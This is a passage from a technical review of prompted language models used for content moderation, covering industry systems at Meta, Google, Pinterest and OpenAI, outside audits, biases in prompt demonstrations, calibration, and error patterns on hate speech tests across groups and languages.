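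Meta's published results vary widely by category of content. In March, it reported that the new systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes. In November, it reported finding 10% more violations with 13% fewer mistakes, averaged over more kinds of content. These averages are probably a better guide to performance on a typical rule. Neither announcement included the error rates behind the percentages.

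Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) puts mistaken removals at less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of items people posted in a quarter. That would allow up to 100 million mistaken removals for every 100 billion items. Meta presents the figure as data on precision, but measuring precision requires comparing mistaken removals with all removals, not with everything people posted.

The same report shows how much a measurement can depend on the people who label the sample. The measured prevalence of nudity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% of views, an apparent increase that Meta attributed to better training for reviewers and changes in how they worked. Meta also said its next reports would use AI tools to help measure prevalence. Part of the later fall in nudity on Facebook, which Meta credits to language models, could therefore come from a change in how it labels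 the sample.

Sources disagree about the role people play in appeals. Meta says that people will keep a key role in appeals against disabled accounts. But Constantin (2026), in *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, reports that users who lose accounts by mistake can often appeal only through more AI.

### Google's review of one ad per cluster

Google Ads has to check images before they can appear as adverts, and running a large model on every image would take too much computation. Qiao, Dogra and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Up LLM Reviews for Google Ads Content Moderation*, describe how Google reduced the work for a rule against nudity and sexually suggestive content:

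1. **Filtering.** Software selects images that resemble known violations, come from accounts with past violations or score highly on older, cheaper models.
2. **Clustering.** It removes duplicates, inactive ads and images that already have labels. It then groups similar images and picks one representative from each cluster.
3. **Review.** A large model that can read images answers a question such as "Does the image contain sexually suggestive content?"
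4. **Propagation.** Software copies the answer to near-duplicates of the image, including ones that arrive later.
5. **Feedback.** The newly labelled violations become starting points for the next search.

Google ran the system on 400 million images from 30 days of traffic. The large model reviewed about 400,000 of them, or 0.1%. Copying its answers to similar images then doubled the number of ads labelled as violations.

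The full process labelled about twice as many images as an older model that didn't use a large language model, with higher precision, so it must have found at least twice as many true violations. This supports Google's claim of twice the recall, but the absolute recall is unknown because nobody knows how many violations there were in total. Google also reports that the system helped remove more than 15% of the views that violating image ads would have received under this rule, but doesn't explain how it estimated the total number of views.

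Copying a decision to near-duplicates saves reviews, but if the model wrongly approves one image, every near-duplicate may stay up. The filtering step can miss an unfamiliar kind of violation, especially if it comes from a new account and the older models give it a low score. The feedback step then looks for more of what the system has already found, much like a search that starts from a narrow seed set.

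Google also used more than a handwritten prompt. Policy experts tested several wordings on a small labelled set. Engineers then added prompt tuning on labelled examples, a step needed only once for each rule. Qiao and colleagues don't report how many examples the tuning took.

### Examples retrieved for each new ad

*Google Ads Content Moderation with RAG* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) describes a later Google system that changes the prompt for every ad. It uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection for relevant material and adds it to the model's input. Here the material is examples for the model to learn from, along with reasoning about them. When a new kind of scam appears, a team using this method can add labelled examples to the collection, and later prompts will include them without retraining.

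Li and colleagues report that the system can enforce against new violation patterns in "O(1) days". In computer science, the notation means an amount that doesn't grow with the size of the problem, so here it suggests a few days but gives no exact number. They also report that the system recognises both known and new violations better than two older kinds of model, one that stores what it has learned in its weights and one that compares each ad with stored examples. The abstract doesn't include error rates or the number of examples a new rule needs.

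Google's earlier expert-labelling experiment trained the model on a few hundred labels, while retrieval puts labelled examples in the prompt. Retrieval makes examples easier to add or correct, but it makes every prompt longer.

### Pinterest's daily measurement

Pinterest uses a prompted model to measure harm rather than remove it. Dobi and colleagues report that the system has run daily for more than a year across several policy areas. Existing safety models give each item a risk score. The system then draws a random sample in which items with more views and higher scores are more likely to be chosen. New items without a score get a typical one so that they can still enter the sample.

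A model that reads both text and images labels the whole sample. Its prompt contains about 3,000 tokens of expert-reviewed policy, and the model returns a label, a short reason and a confidence rating. Dobi and colleagues don't mention demonstrations, so the prompt may be zero-shot. The final estimate corrects for each item's chance of selection, as in the weighted samples described earlier.

At the same labelling budget, choosing items by risk score as well as views made violations 6 to 11 times as common in the sample. Depending on the policy, Pinterest labels 10,000 to 100,000 items a day, which is enough to detect a week-to-week change of 5.0–6.5% in prevalence. It can use the same sample to compare countries, parts of the app, or older and newer content.

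Dobi and colleagues report that the model labels a sample about 15 times faster than people do, at less than a tenth of the cost. Tian, Paine and colleagues (2026) report a cost saving of more than 30-fold in *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest*, but they compare the model with three people who each label every item and take a majority vote. If three reviews cost three times as much as one, the two estimates roughly agree.

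The company withholds its absolute prevalence figures, so outsiders can check the statistical method but not the measured level of harm.

### Why false positives come first

If the labeller finds half of all violations every day, the measured prevalence is half the true value, but a real doubling still shows up as a doubling. False positives instead add a nearly fixed amount to the measured prevalence.

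With perfect recall and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, measured prevalence would rise only from about 0.11% to 0.12% if true prevalence doubled from 0.01% to 0.02%. Pinterest therefore chooses the prompts that produce the fewest false positives while keeping recall above a set minimum.

Tian and colleagues compared possible labellers on a gold set of adult content. The table shows each labeller's difference from a single non-expert reviewer, in percentage points.

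| Labeller | Recall | False-positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of three reviewers | +4.0 | −2.8 | +3.4 |
| GPT-4.1, balanced prompt | +9.0 | +20.0 | −0.5 |
| GPT-5, balanced prompt | +13.5 | +16.5 | +3.1 |
| GPT-5, prompt for few false positives | −10.3 | −0.5 | −6.8 |

The balanced GPT-5 prompt would be a poor choice for a rare category because it wrongly flags many more harmless items than a single reviewer does, even though its F1 is nearly as high as that of three reviewers. The gold set has roughly equal numbers of positives and negatives and includes many borderline cases, so false-positive rates on ordinary content are probably much lower.

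Dobi and colleagues conclude that the automated system performs on par with people, citing accuracy within about 3.2% and F1 within about 0.5% of human reviewers. Those differences match GPT-4.1's results in the study by Tian and colleagues, where the model's false-positive rate was 20 points higher than the reviewer's. More recent tests support the claim better. In one policy area, a majority vote of three model answers had a false-positive rate 2.7 points lower than a single reviewer's, although its recall was also 5 points lower.

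### How Pinterest checks the labels

Before Pinterest publishes a new metric, the model has to do well enough on a gold set and come close to the majority vote of three people. Reviewers then keep checking a random part of the daily sample. Tian and colleagues describe two further checks. One tests the model on newly added gold items to see whether it is failing on new kinds of content. The other tests the same model and prompt on an old version of the gold set to see whether a bug or another technical change has altered its answers.

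A small model helps extend the gold set by estimating the probability that each item is already in it. Items with low estimates differ most from what the set contains, so they go to experts. Discriminative active learning, the strategy that found the most hate against omitted religious groups, works on the same principle.

Experts can also relabel the gold set when a policy changes. Before anyone enforces the new rule, they can compare the old and new labels to see which kinds of content it affects.

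Pinterest normally reports its figures without correcting for labelling errors. It applies Rogan and Gladen's correction if the model's false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence, or if the model's labels drift too far from people's. For a measured prevalence of 0.1%, the false-positive limit is about 0.01%. By the 3/n rule, showing that the rate is below 0.01% requires testing the model on 30,000 harmless items without a single false flag. A cheap model can label the sample, but people still have to do a lot of work to check it.

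### Open models that take a policy as a prompt

A platform without its own large model can download OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which applies whatever policy the platform gives it and comes in versions with about 20 billion and 120 billion parameters. It is based on an internal tool called Safety Reasoner, which OpenAI trained by rewarding it for matching experts' judgments. In some product launches, this kind of safety reasoning used as much as 16% of all computation.

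OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) tests the models with several policies in the prompt at once. An answer counts as correct only if the model gets every policy right.

| Model | All policies correct | F1, OpenAI's 2022 test set | F1, ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 120 billion | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 20 billion | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
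| GPT-5, with reasoning | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss, 120 billion, without the extra training | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |

The model's accuracy on each policy can be much higher than its multi-policy score of 46.3%, because that score requires it to get every policy right at once. OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies, but if there were ten and errors on each were independent, the model would be right about 93% of the time on any one policy. The extra training raised the multi-policy score by about 14 points but raised scores on the public test sets by only two or three. The smaller version did about as well as the larger one on those sets.

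OpenAI described limits on the model's speed and accuracy at launch, and the report also warns that its written reasoning can contain invented content, including rules that aren't in the policy it received. In March 2026, OpenAI added ready-made prompts with *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026), so developers can start from a written policy for teenagers instead of drafting one.

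Newer models of this kind are smaller. In August 2026, the French company Mistral AI released Shieldstral, a model with 3 billion parameters that accepts policies in plain language (Channel Insider, *Mistral Unveils Shieldstral, a 3B AI Safety Model for Custom Content Moderation*, 2026). *Mistral AI Releases Shieldstral 1.0 3B* reports an F1 of 84.9% on text, about the same as a model with 20 billion parameters. Shieldstral returns a continuous score without writing out its reasoning, which makes it better suited to ranking a large pool. It was trained on 54.1 million samples. It is weaker on less common languages, disguised text and long documents, and Mistral AI says it is still working on languages and long documents.

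*Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (Singh, Doshi and colleagues, 2026) reports that NVIDIA's 4-billion-parameter model averaged an F1 of 85% on two tests with custom policies, compared with 83% for the best alternative. Asking the model to reason first didn't raise the average. It wrongly flagged an average of 3.0% of harmless diagrams, exam questions and documents, and most of these errors were on scanned forms and similar documents. With that false-positive rate and a recall of 80%, reviewers searching a pool where 0.04% of items are positive would read about 95 flagged items for each positive they found.

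### An outside test on Bluesky

Independent evidence about working moderation systems is rare because platforms seldom publish their moderation decisions, but Bluesky does. For *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) collected Bluesky posts and their moderation labels, then labelled 4,000 posts themselves. These included 1,000 random posts, of which they judged 2.7% to be harmful.

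The models received either Bluesky's policy, which is about 3,000 words long, or about 100 labeled example posts, including ten typical posts for each kind of violation. The table shows results on the random posts.

| Filter | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bluesky's own moderation | 100% | 12% | 22% |
| Gemini 3.5, policy | 55% | 67% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.5, examples | 53% | 67% | 59% |
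| Gemma 4, policy | 42% | 67% | 52% |
| Gemma 4, examples | 31% | 92% | 47% |
| Llama Guard 4, policy | 16% | 50% | 24% |
| Shieldstral, policy | 7% | 96% | 13% |

Prompted general models clearly found more of the harmful posts than Bluesky had. The size of the gap is uncertain because the recall figures are consistent with only 24 harmful posts, of which Bluesky had caught three. A recall of three in 24 has a 95% interval from about 3% to 32%. The comparison also favours the models because Bluesky relies on human moderators to label rudeness, intolerance and threats, and they may never have seen most of these posts. The researchers who supplied the correct labels were not professional moderators.

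The examples gave no advantage over the written policy. They made Gemma about 6.5 times slower and labelling with Gemini 2.7 times as expensive. Choosing the ten violations most similar to each post, instead of typical ones, made most models worse because they flagged too many posts. Other systems that retrieve examples may have the same problem, although this test may have made retrieval look worse than it needs to be. Bluesky had labelled all the retrieved posts as violations, and the safe examples came from a separate collection. Including similar but harmless posts might have helped the models avoid flagging too much.

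Shieldstral's result shows that a model can have a good F1 and still wrongly flag many harmless posts. It flagged 34% of the random posts, which implies that it wrongly flagged about 33% of the harmless ones. If half the posts in a test set were harmful, the same error rates would give an F1 of about 84%, close to its published score on text. A higher threshold might have reduced the false positives. The general Mistral model used for comparison had an F1 of 35%, so special training for safety did not help here.

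Even Gemini wrongly flagged about 1.3% of the harmless random posts. In a search for something rarer, with a base rate of 0.04%, reviewers would read about 50 flagged posts for each harmful one they found. Gemini flagged none of another 1,000 posts from verified news outlets, universities and similar organisations, so the false-positive rate depends heavily on the kind of text.

Turk (2026), in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, argues that a policy in a prompt can't fully control a model's decisions. Majumdar and colleagues found some support for this. When Gemma and another open model, Qwen, classified a post differently, they tended to cite different parts of the same policy. The researchers often couldn't settle which was right. Two of them judged these cases separately, with only fair agreement (kappa = 0.27).

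### Where people and models do the work

Help Net Security's *Google study finds LLMs are embedded at every stage of abuse detection* reports that platforms usually send easy cases to small models and keep large ones for ambiguous content to reduce cost. The systems differ more in which decisions they leave to the small models.

| System | Cheap models and software | Prompted model | People |
|---|---|---|---|
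| Meta, 2021 | existing classifiers work alongside it | compares posts with a policy | write policies and label earlier violations |
| Google Ads, 2024 | choose images and copy decisions to similar ones | reviews one image per cluster | write and test the prompt |
| Pinterest | set each item's chance of selection | labels the sample | maintain the gold set and check some labels |
| OpenAI, biology and self-harm | pick out content on the topic | applies the detailed policy | provide judgments for training |
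| Meta, 2026 | earlier automated systems | takes over much of human review | train and test the systems and make the most serious decisions |

At Google and OpenAI, a filter that uses less compute runs first, and the large model doesn't review anything it discards. Google's filter can still be worthwhile. When Majumdar and colleagues collected the unlabelled Bluesky posts most similar to known violations, 35% were harmful, about 13 times the share among random posts. But this result provides little evidence about how well such a search finds violations unlike the known ones.

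Pinterest's risk scores can't completely exclude any item from the sample, so kinds of violation that the scores overlook will still turn up occasionally. Google or OpenAI could similarly estimate what their first step misses by sending a small random sample of the discarded items to the large model and having people check some of its answers.

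## Stress tests and error audits

A stress test changes one part of a prompt or a text and records which decisions change. Reordering the demonstrations could change GPT-3's accuracy by almost 40 percentage points, but it usually changes current models' accuracy by a few points. Audits of hate speech filters find more persistent errors. Many models flag people who quote hate speech to condemn it, and some miss insults aimed at women but catch the same insults aimed at another group. Reviewing only flagged text will reveal the false positives but not the harmful content that the filter missed.

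### A new draw of demonstrations

In *SMARTER*, Nghiem, Sachdeva and Daumé (2025) measured how much results depend on the choice of prompt examples. They drew 16 random examples per class, tested GPT-5-chat and three other models, and repeated this with two more random seeds. The table shows GPT-5-chat's macro F1.

| Task | No demonstrations | Lowest of three draws | Mean | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
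| Hate, offensive or normal | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Explicit hate, implicit hate or neither | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Six kinds of implicit hate | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.51 |

The range from 0.29 to 0.51 is less alarming than it looks, because it comes from sorting tweets that are all hateful into six kinds, such as irony and incitement. The prompt for that task held 96 demonstrations, 16 per class, and even the best draw of examples did worse than a prompt with none. The other two tasks are closer to filtering, because the model also had to recognise harmless posts. On those two, demonstrations raised the model's average score by six and nine points.

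GPT-4o mini did worse with demonstrations on all three tasks, falling from 0.50 to an average of 0.29 on the first. Before relying on a few-shot prompt, a team should therefore compare it with a zero-shot one. Three draws of demonstrations are too few to estimate the spread in scores precisely. Training avoided the bad draws but required more labels. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on up to 256 examples per class scored 0.60 on the six-way task.

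*Seeing the Unseen* left one of 12 kinds of illicit promotion, such as gambling or weapon sales, out of the demonstrations at a time and tested the model on the missing kind. Performance fell by less than 6% for more than half of the kinds, but it fell further for up to five. This suggests that a narrow seed set harms a prompted model less than it harms a small classifier. Removing the labels from the demonstrations was much worse, raising the false-positive rate from 8% to 42%.

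### Majority-label, recency and common-token bias

Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, put four labelled film reviews into a prompt and tried every order. On a GPT-3 model with 2.7 billion parameters, reordering alone could move accuracy from 54%, barely better than guessing, to 93%. They traced the instability to three biases:

- **Majority-label bias.** The model favours the answer that appears most often in the demonstrations.
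- **Recency bias.** It favours answers near the end of the prompt. After three positive reviews and one negative one, it answered "Negative" nearly 90% of the time.
- **Common-token bias.** It favours words that are common in its training text. When 14 topics were equally common, GPT-3 chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

Together these biases usually shift all the scores in one direction. The sample prompt about dangerous dares ends with a "No", so recency bias would tend to lower every comment's score. A uniform shift, like a base-rate adjustment, doesn't change the ranking, but a team using a fixed threshold of 0.5 would miss more dares because the scores are lower.

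Zhao and colleagues' remedy, contextual calibration, estimates the shift by asking the model to classify a text with no content, such as "N/A". In one prompt with two demonstrations, "N/A" scored 61.8% positive and 38.2% negative. The method divides each answer's probability by the probability that the same answer received for "N/A":

corrected "Positive" = 0.60 / 0.618 = 0.97

corrected "Negative" = 0.40 / 0.382 = 1.05

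A review that scored 60% positive before the correction counts as negative after it. For a yes-or-no question, the correction has the same effect as raising the threshold from 50% to 61.8%.

With four demonstrations, calibration raised the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy on news topics from 61.0% to 85.9%. The standard deviation across sets of demonstrations fell from 10.9 to 1.3 points. On film reviews, where the model was already 93.6% accurate, calibration added only 0.7 points.

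The method suits rare harms less well because it assumes that an empty text should score 0.5, even though an empty comment isn't a dare. If "N/A" scores 0.25 in the sample prompt, that low score may be correct, yet calibration would raise the quarry comment's score from 0.40 to 0.67. Setting the threshold on labelled comments avoids this assumption. Zhao and colleagues found that a threshold of 0.68 gave 94% accuracy for a prompt that produced many false positives at 0.5.

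Calibration could help more when software picks new demonstrations for every comment. Each comment then has its own prompt with its own bias, and differences between these biases can change how the comments rank. Correcting them requires an extra "N/A" query for each prompt.

Later methods estimate the bias differently. The survey *Calibration in Deep Learning* (2023) describes one that replaces "N/A" with random words from the task's own texts. It also describes batch calibration, which addresses cases where such estimates are inaccurate. All of these methods need the probabilities of the answers, so they can't correct a model that returns only text. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) describes another bias, related to the length of the label, which doesn't affect "Yes" and "No" if each is a single token.

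### Order effects in current models

The same biases persist in newer models, though they are usually weaker. *Order Matters* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on topic classification, exam questions and maths, using ten sets of demonstrations in ten orders each. Reordering a set changed accuracy almost as much as replacing the whole set, with average standard deviations of 2.0 and 2.3 points respectively. For GPT-5-nano, order mattered slightly more than the choice of examples.

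Using labelled data to choose the order of the prompt's examples recovered most of the lost accuracy. On classification tasks, trying 16 to 32 orders was enough to reach more than 98% of the best order's accuracy, and about 250 labelled examples were enough to compare them. However, on two maths datasets, the best order for one was no better than a random order for the other.

Illicit promotion posts are closer to the texts a harm filter would see. On a balanced test of these posts, the F1 of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model varied with a standard deviation of 4.8 points when eight demonstrations were reordered. The standard deviation was 1.5 points with 16 demonstrations and 0.6 with 64. *Seeing the Unseen* found that the model flagged many more harmless posts when all the illicit examples were at the end of the prompt. Putting the benign examples last reduced false positives but risked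 missing illicit posts.

Mixing the classes and using at least 16 demonstrations is therefore an easy way to reduce sensitivity to their order. For shorter prompts, *Seeing the Unseen* suggests averaging over several orders but does not measure the benefit. Averaging over four orders takes about four times the computation.

Other recent tests found small effects. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026), reordering 12 demonstrations left the average result unchanged, although later demonstrations had more influence. *Maya a1* (2026) rotated the answer options given to a 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model, which changed at most 2.4% of its answers. *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) found weaker majority-label and recency effects in larger models and in those trained to follow instructions. *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (2026), however, reports that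 resistance to majority-label bias varies widely between models and tasks, so a team still has to test its own prompt.

### Harmless text that filters flag

Functional tests sort errors by the kind of text that causes them. HateCheck, an English test suite from 2021, contains 3,728 short statements in 29 groups. Eighteen groups contain different forms of hate, such as "I hate immigrants", and 11 contain harmless statements that resemble it, such as "Let me be clear: I don't hate immigrants". HateCheck defines hate speech as abuse aimed at people for belonging to a protected group, so an insult to one person or to a profession doesn't count.

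*Tailoring In-Context Learning Techniques for Definition-Based Hate Speech Detection* (Bateni, 2026) ran HateCheck on three models with two to three billion parameters, using 12 combinations of definition and demonstrations for each. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) ran it on larger models, including Llama 3, with zero-shot prompts. The table gives the share of harmless statements that each model flagged, alongside results for a 2021 BERT classifier.

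| Harmless statement | BERT, fine-tuned | Llama 3, average over definitions | Bateni's models, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insult to an individual | 72% | 62% | 77% |
| Insult to an unprotected group | 65% | 59% | 66% |
| Quotation of hate to condemn it | 73% | 94% | 62% |
| Reference to hate to condemn it | 71% | 80% | 57% |
| Slur reclaimed by the group it targets | 61% | 71% | 36% |
| Hateful statement with a negation | 87% | 37% | 21% |
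| Swearing without hate | 1% | 6% | 16% |

The prompted models handle negation much better than BERT did, but handle insults to individuals about as badly. Overall, Bateni's models flagged 32% of the harmless statements and missed 4% of the hateful ones. If those rates held in a large pool, hate would be only about three times as common in the flagged text as in a random sample. Ordinary comments are easier to classify, however, because HateCheck's harmless statements deliberately resemble hateful ones.

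Models can also flag text just because it mentions a group. Llama 3 flagged 15% of positive statements about protected groups and 8% of neutral ones. *Lost in Moderation* (2025), an audit of commercial moderation services, cites earlier work in which off-the-shelf detectors had similar problems with counter-speech, reclaimed slurs and references to marginalised groups.

Newer models make far fewer of these errors. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) ran HateCheck in September 2026 on four commercial models: DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash. All four had a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on hateful and on harmless statements) above 95%. MiniMax still flagged 27 of 173 statements (16%) that quote hate to condemn it. Its explanations noted the quotation but still treated the quoted words as hateful.

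A raw comparison between groups can mislead. GLM flagged 10.4% of the harmless statements about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. But eight of its 13 errors were on reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes only for some groups. When Wang and Song compared identical sentences, the gap shrank to 3.6 points.

The remedy that worked best in Bateni's tests was choosing the eight demonstrations most similar to each statement, four from each class. This raised macro F1 by up to 14.5 points over a zero-shot prompt. In the best combination, the model flagged 8% of the harmless statements and missed 4% of the hateful ones. Bateni warns that the gain is probably inflated, because the demonstrations came from HateCheck itself. For example, the closest match for "I hate women" was "I despise women". Bluesky posts have no such near-copies, and choosing similar demonstrations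 made most models worse on them.

Adding a definition helped much less. It changed macro F1 by between −4.2 and +7.5 points, and the only clear gains came from the smallest model without demonstrations. Reviewers are therefore still the most dependable remedy for false positives, although they require extra labels. If a pool contains five condemnations for each hateful comment they quote, a filter that flags every condemnation has a precision of at most 17%. Reviewers can reject those flags, whereas an automatic system would delete the condemnations.

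### Harmful text that filters miss

Wang and Song measured misses by group using 325 hateful sentences from HateCheck. Each sentence appears in seven versions that differ only in the group named: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims or immigrants.

excess miss rate = miss rate for one group − average miss rate for the other six

The models missed hate against women more often than hate against other groups, by 8.3 percentage points with Hy4, 4.4 with DeepSeek and 1.6 with GLM. Hy4 missed 32 of the 325 sentences about women, or about 10%, compared with roughly 1.5% for the other groups. A platform that used Hy4 to measure hate would therefore understate hate against women slightly more than other hate. The effect is modest on these short, explicit sentences, but it isn't visible in the overall accuracy, which is high.

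The models' explanations suggest that they missed some attacks on women because they treated the sentences as personal dislike. Hy4 described "I have so much disdain for these women" this way, but called the same sentence about trans people an attack on a group. Its explanations differed in this way for 22 of the 30 sentences that it missed when they were about women but caught when they were about another group. Such explanations don't necessarily reveal how a model reached its answer, but reviewers can test the pattern.

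Adding HateCheck's definition, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, did not reliably close the gap. Hy4's excess for women fell from 8.3 to 6.7 points and DeepSeek's from 4.4 to 2.6, but both drops could be due to chance. The definition doesn't list immigration status, and Hy4's excess for immigrants rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points. Hy4 missed 13 statements that it had caught without the definition, and its output gave the omission of immigrants from the definition as the reason. A policy team could add immigration status to the list and repeat the test, which Wang and Song did not do.

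Models also miss indirect insults. Averaged over definitions, Mistral missed 42% of HateCheck's implicitly derogatory statements, Flan-T5 missed 29%, and Llama 3 missed less than 6%. But Llama 3 also flagged most condemnations of hate, so its low miss rate may partly reflect a tendency to flag anything that mentions hate. One alternative is to fine-tune an embedding model, which worked well for Cheremetiev and colleagues on implicit hate from unfamiliar datasets.

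The same kind of test can reveal gaps in other categories without a search for rare positives. For dangerous dares, a team could write 50 sentences with a blank in each and fill the blank with "roof", "train" and "quarry" in turn. If the filter caught the roof dares but missed the train dares, the team would know to add examples of train dares.

### Weaker results in other languages and dialects

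Errors also vary by language. *SEAHateCheck* (Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues, 2026) adapts HateCheck for Southeast Asia, with statements checked by native speakers. The paper combines these tests with an earlier suite for Singapore to cover eight languages and varieties, including Singlish, a local form of English. The table shows F1 without fine-tuning, except in the last column.

| Language | OpenAI o3 | DeepSeek | Gemma | Gemma, fine-tuned |
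|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesian | 89% | 74% | 80% | 82% |
| Vietnamese | 88% | 77% | 83% | 89% |
| Tamil | 86% | 68% | 78% | 81% |
| Malay | 86% | 76% | 78% | 78% |
| Mandarin | 83% | 67% | 77% | 65% |
| Singlish | 83% | 77% | 74% | 86% |
| Tagalog | 83% | 66% | 77% | 80% |
| Thai | 80% | 67% | 77% | 82% |

The model mattered more than the language. o3 and DeepSeek were 18 points apart in Tamil, while o3's best and worst languages were nine points apart. The table has no English results from the same tests, so it can't show how much performance fell from English.

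Ng and colleagues fine-tuned the open models on about 44,000 labelled posts, mostly from social media. This raised Gemma's score by 12 points in Singlish and six in Thai, but lowered it by 12 in Mandarin. The Mandarin tests include disguised spellings that may have been rare in the training data. Because fine-tuning can improve a model's performance in one language while worsening it in another, a team has to retest all of them.

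F1 alone doesn't show whether a model produces too many false positives or misses too much in a given language. The models generally recognised open threats and slurs, and did worst on statements that quote or mention hate to condemn it. Reviewers can correct those false positives when they check the flagged text. Results on implicit insults were uneven, especially where the meaning depends on local idioms, and reviewing flagged text would not recover the insults the models missed.

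Wang and Song cite earlier studies in which deployed classifiers flagged African American English too often. HateCheck has no separate test for dialect, so its results can't show whether prompted models still do this. Singlish is the only English variety in these tests, and each model's Singlish score reflects both dialect and the other difficulties that HateCheck covers.

### Refusals and missing answers

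A model may refuse to classify offensive text or return something other than a label. In *Seeing the Unseen*, a Gemma model with two billion parameters failed to give a valid label up to 59% of the time. The study doesn't establish whether the model refused or ignored the required format, and it excluded the model from further tests.

Bateni found almost no such failures. Only one of about 134,000 classifications of HateCheck statements still had no usable label after up to four retries, because of a misspelling. One of the three models was a small Gemma 2, so small models don't always fail this way. Cheremetiev and colleagues avoided refusals in a related task by using an uncensored Llama 2 model to write background notes on tweets, but did not measure how many refusals this prevented.

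How the software handles missing answers matters more than how often they occur. If it records every refusal as "No", the filter may silently discard some of the most offensive comments. The software can instead send refused comments to a second model or to people for review. Comparing the probabilities the model assigns to "Yes" and "No" also gives a score when the model would have written a refusal, but that score needs to be tested for accuracy.

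### Model updates and reworded policies

A prompt that passes these tests can fail them later if the provider changes the model. In an article on Google's survey of moderation research, Help Net Security reports that toxicity scores from the same service have varied significantly between evaluations. The article gives no figures, so the size of the variation is unclear.

The number of flagged comments is easy to track, but it mainly shows increases in false positives. The filter with a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 1% flags 10,316 comments in the pool of one million. If an update doubles the false-positive rate, the total nearly doubles. If an update instead cuts recall to 40%, the total falls by only 160, or 1.6%, even though half of the correct flags are lost.

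Running the filter again on a fixed set of known positives would reveal that loss. If it caught 80 of 100 before the update and 40 afterwards, the team could return to the earlier version or revise the prompt. Pinterest runs this kind of check on an old gold set. The team should also run it after every policy change, since Hy4's new misses on immigrants came from an added definition that looked like an improvement. They should add new examples to the set regularly, because people who know about a filter can change how they write to avoid it.

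### Second models and expert review

Adding a second model helps when the two models make different mistakes. MiniMax had only two of the misses specific to women, compared with Hy4's 30, so accepting a flag from either model would probably recover most of what Hy4 missed. The combined false-positive rate would be at most the sum of the two models' rates. If each filter wrongly flagged 1% of the pool, together they would produce up to 20,000 false flags instead of 10,000. Reviewers would need more time to check these, but the extra flags would not cause any harmful text to be missed. Majority voting is riskier because it can discard a correct flag that only one model raised.

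Wang and Song checked how often all four models were wrong about the same statement. Independent errors would have produced about 2.7 such cases, but there were 26, or 9.5 times as many. In 24 of them, the models flagged abuse of individuals or unprotected groups, which HateCheck doesn't count as hate speech. At most two were hateful statements that every model missed. Combining flags from different models should therefore miss few explicitly hateful sentences, though all the models could still miss coded language.

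Expert review of disagreements, as in Google's search for clickbait, helps find unclear rules and mistakes by a single model. It would not have found the 26 shared errors, because the models agreed on them.

Sending only uncertain answers to experts works for some models and not for others. Wang and Song asked each model for a confidence score with its answer. With GLM, a randomly chosen correct answer had a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one about 93% of the time. With MiniMax the figure was 78%, and 84% of its errors had a score of at least 0.9. Confidence in wrong answers didn't differ systematically between groups, so a confidence threshold would not single out the missed insults to women.

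Help Net Security reports that research has found fluent explanations make human moderators more likely to accept incorrect reasoning. Asking experts to label a comment before they see the model's explanation would keep it from influencing their label.
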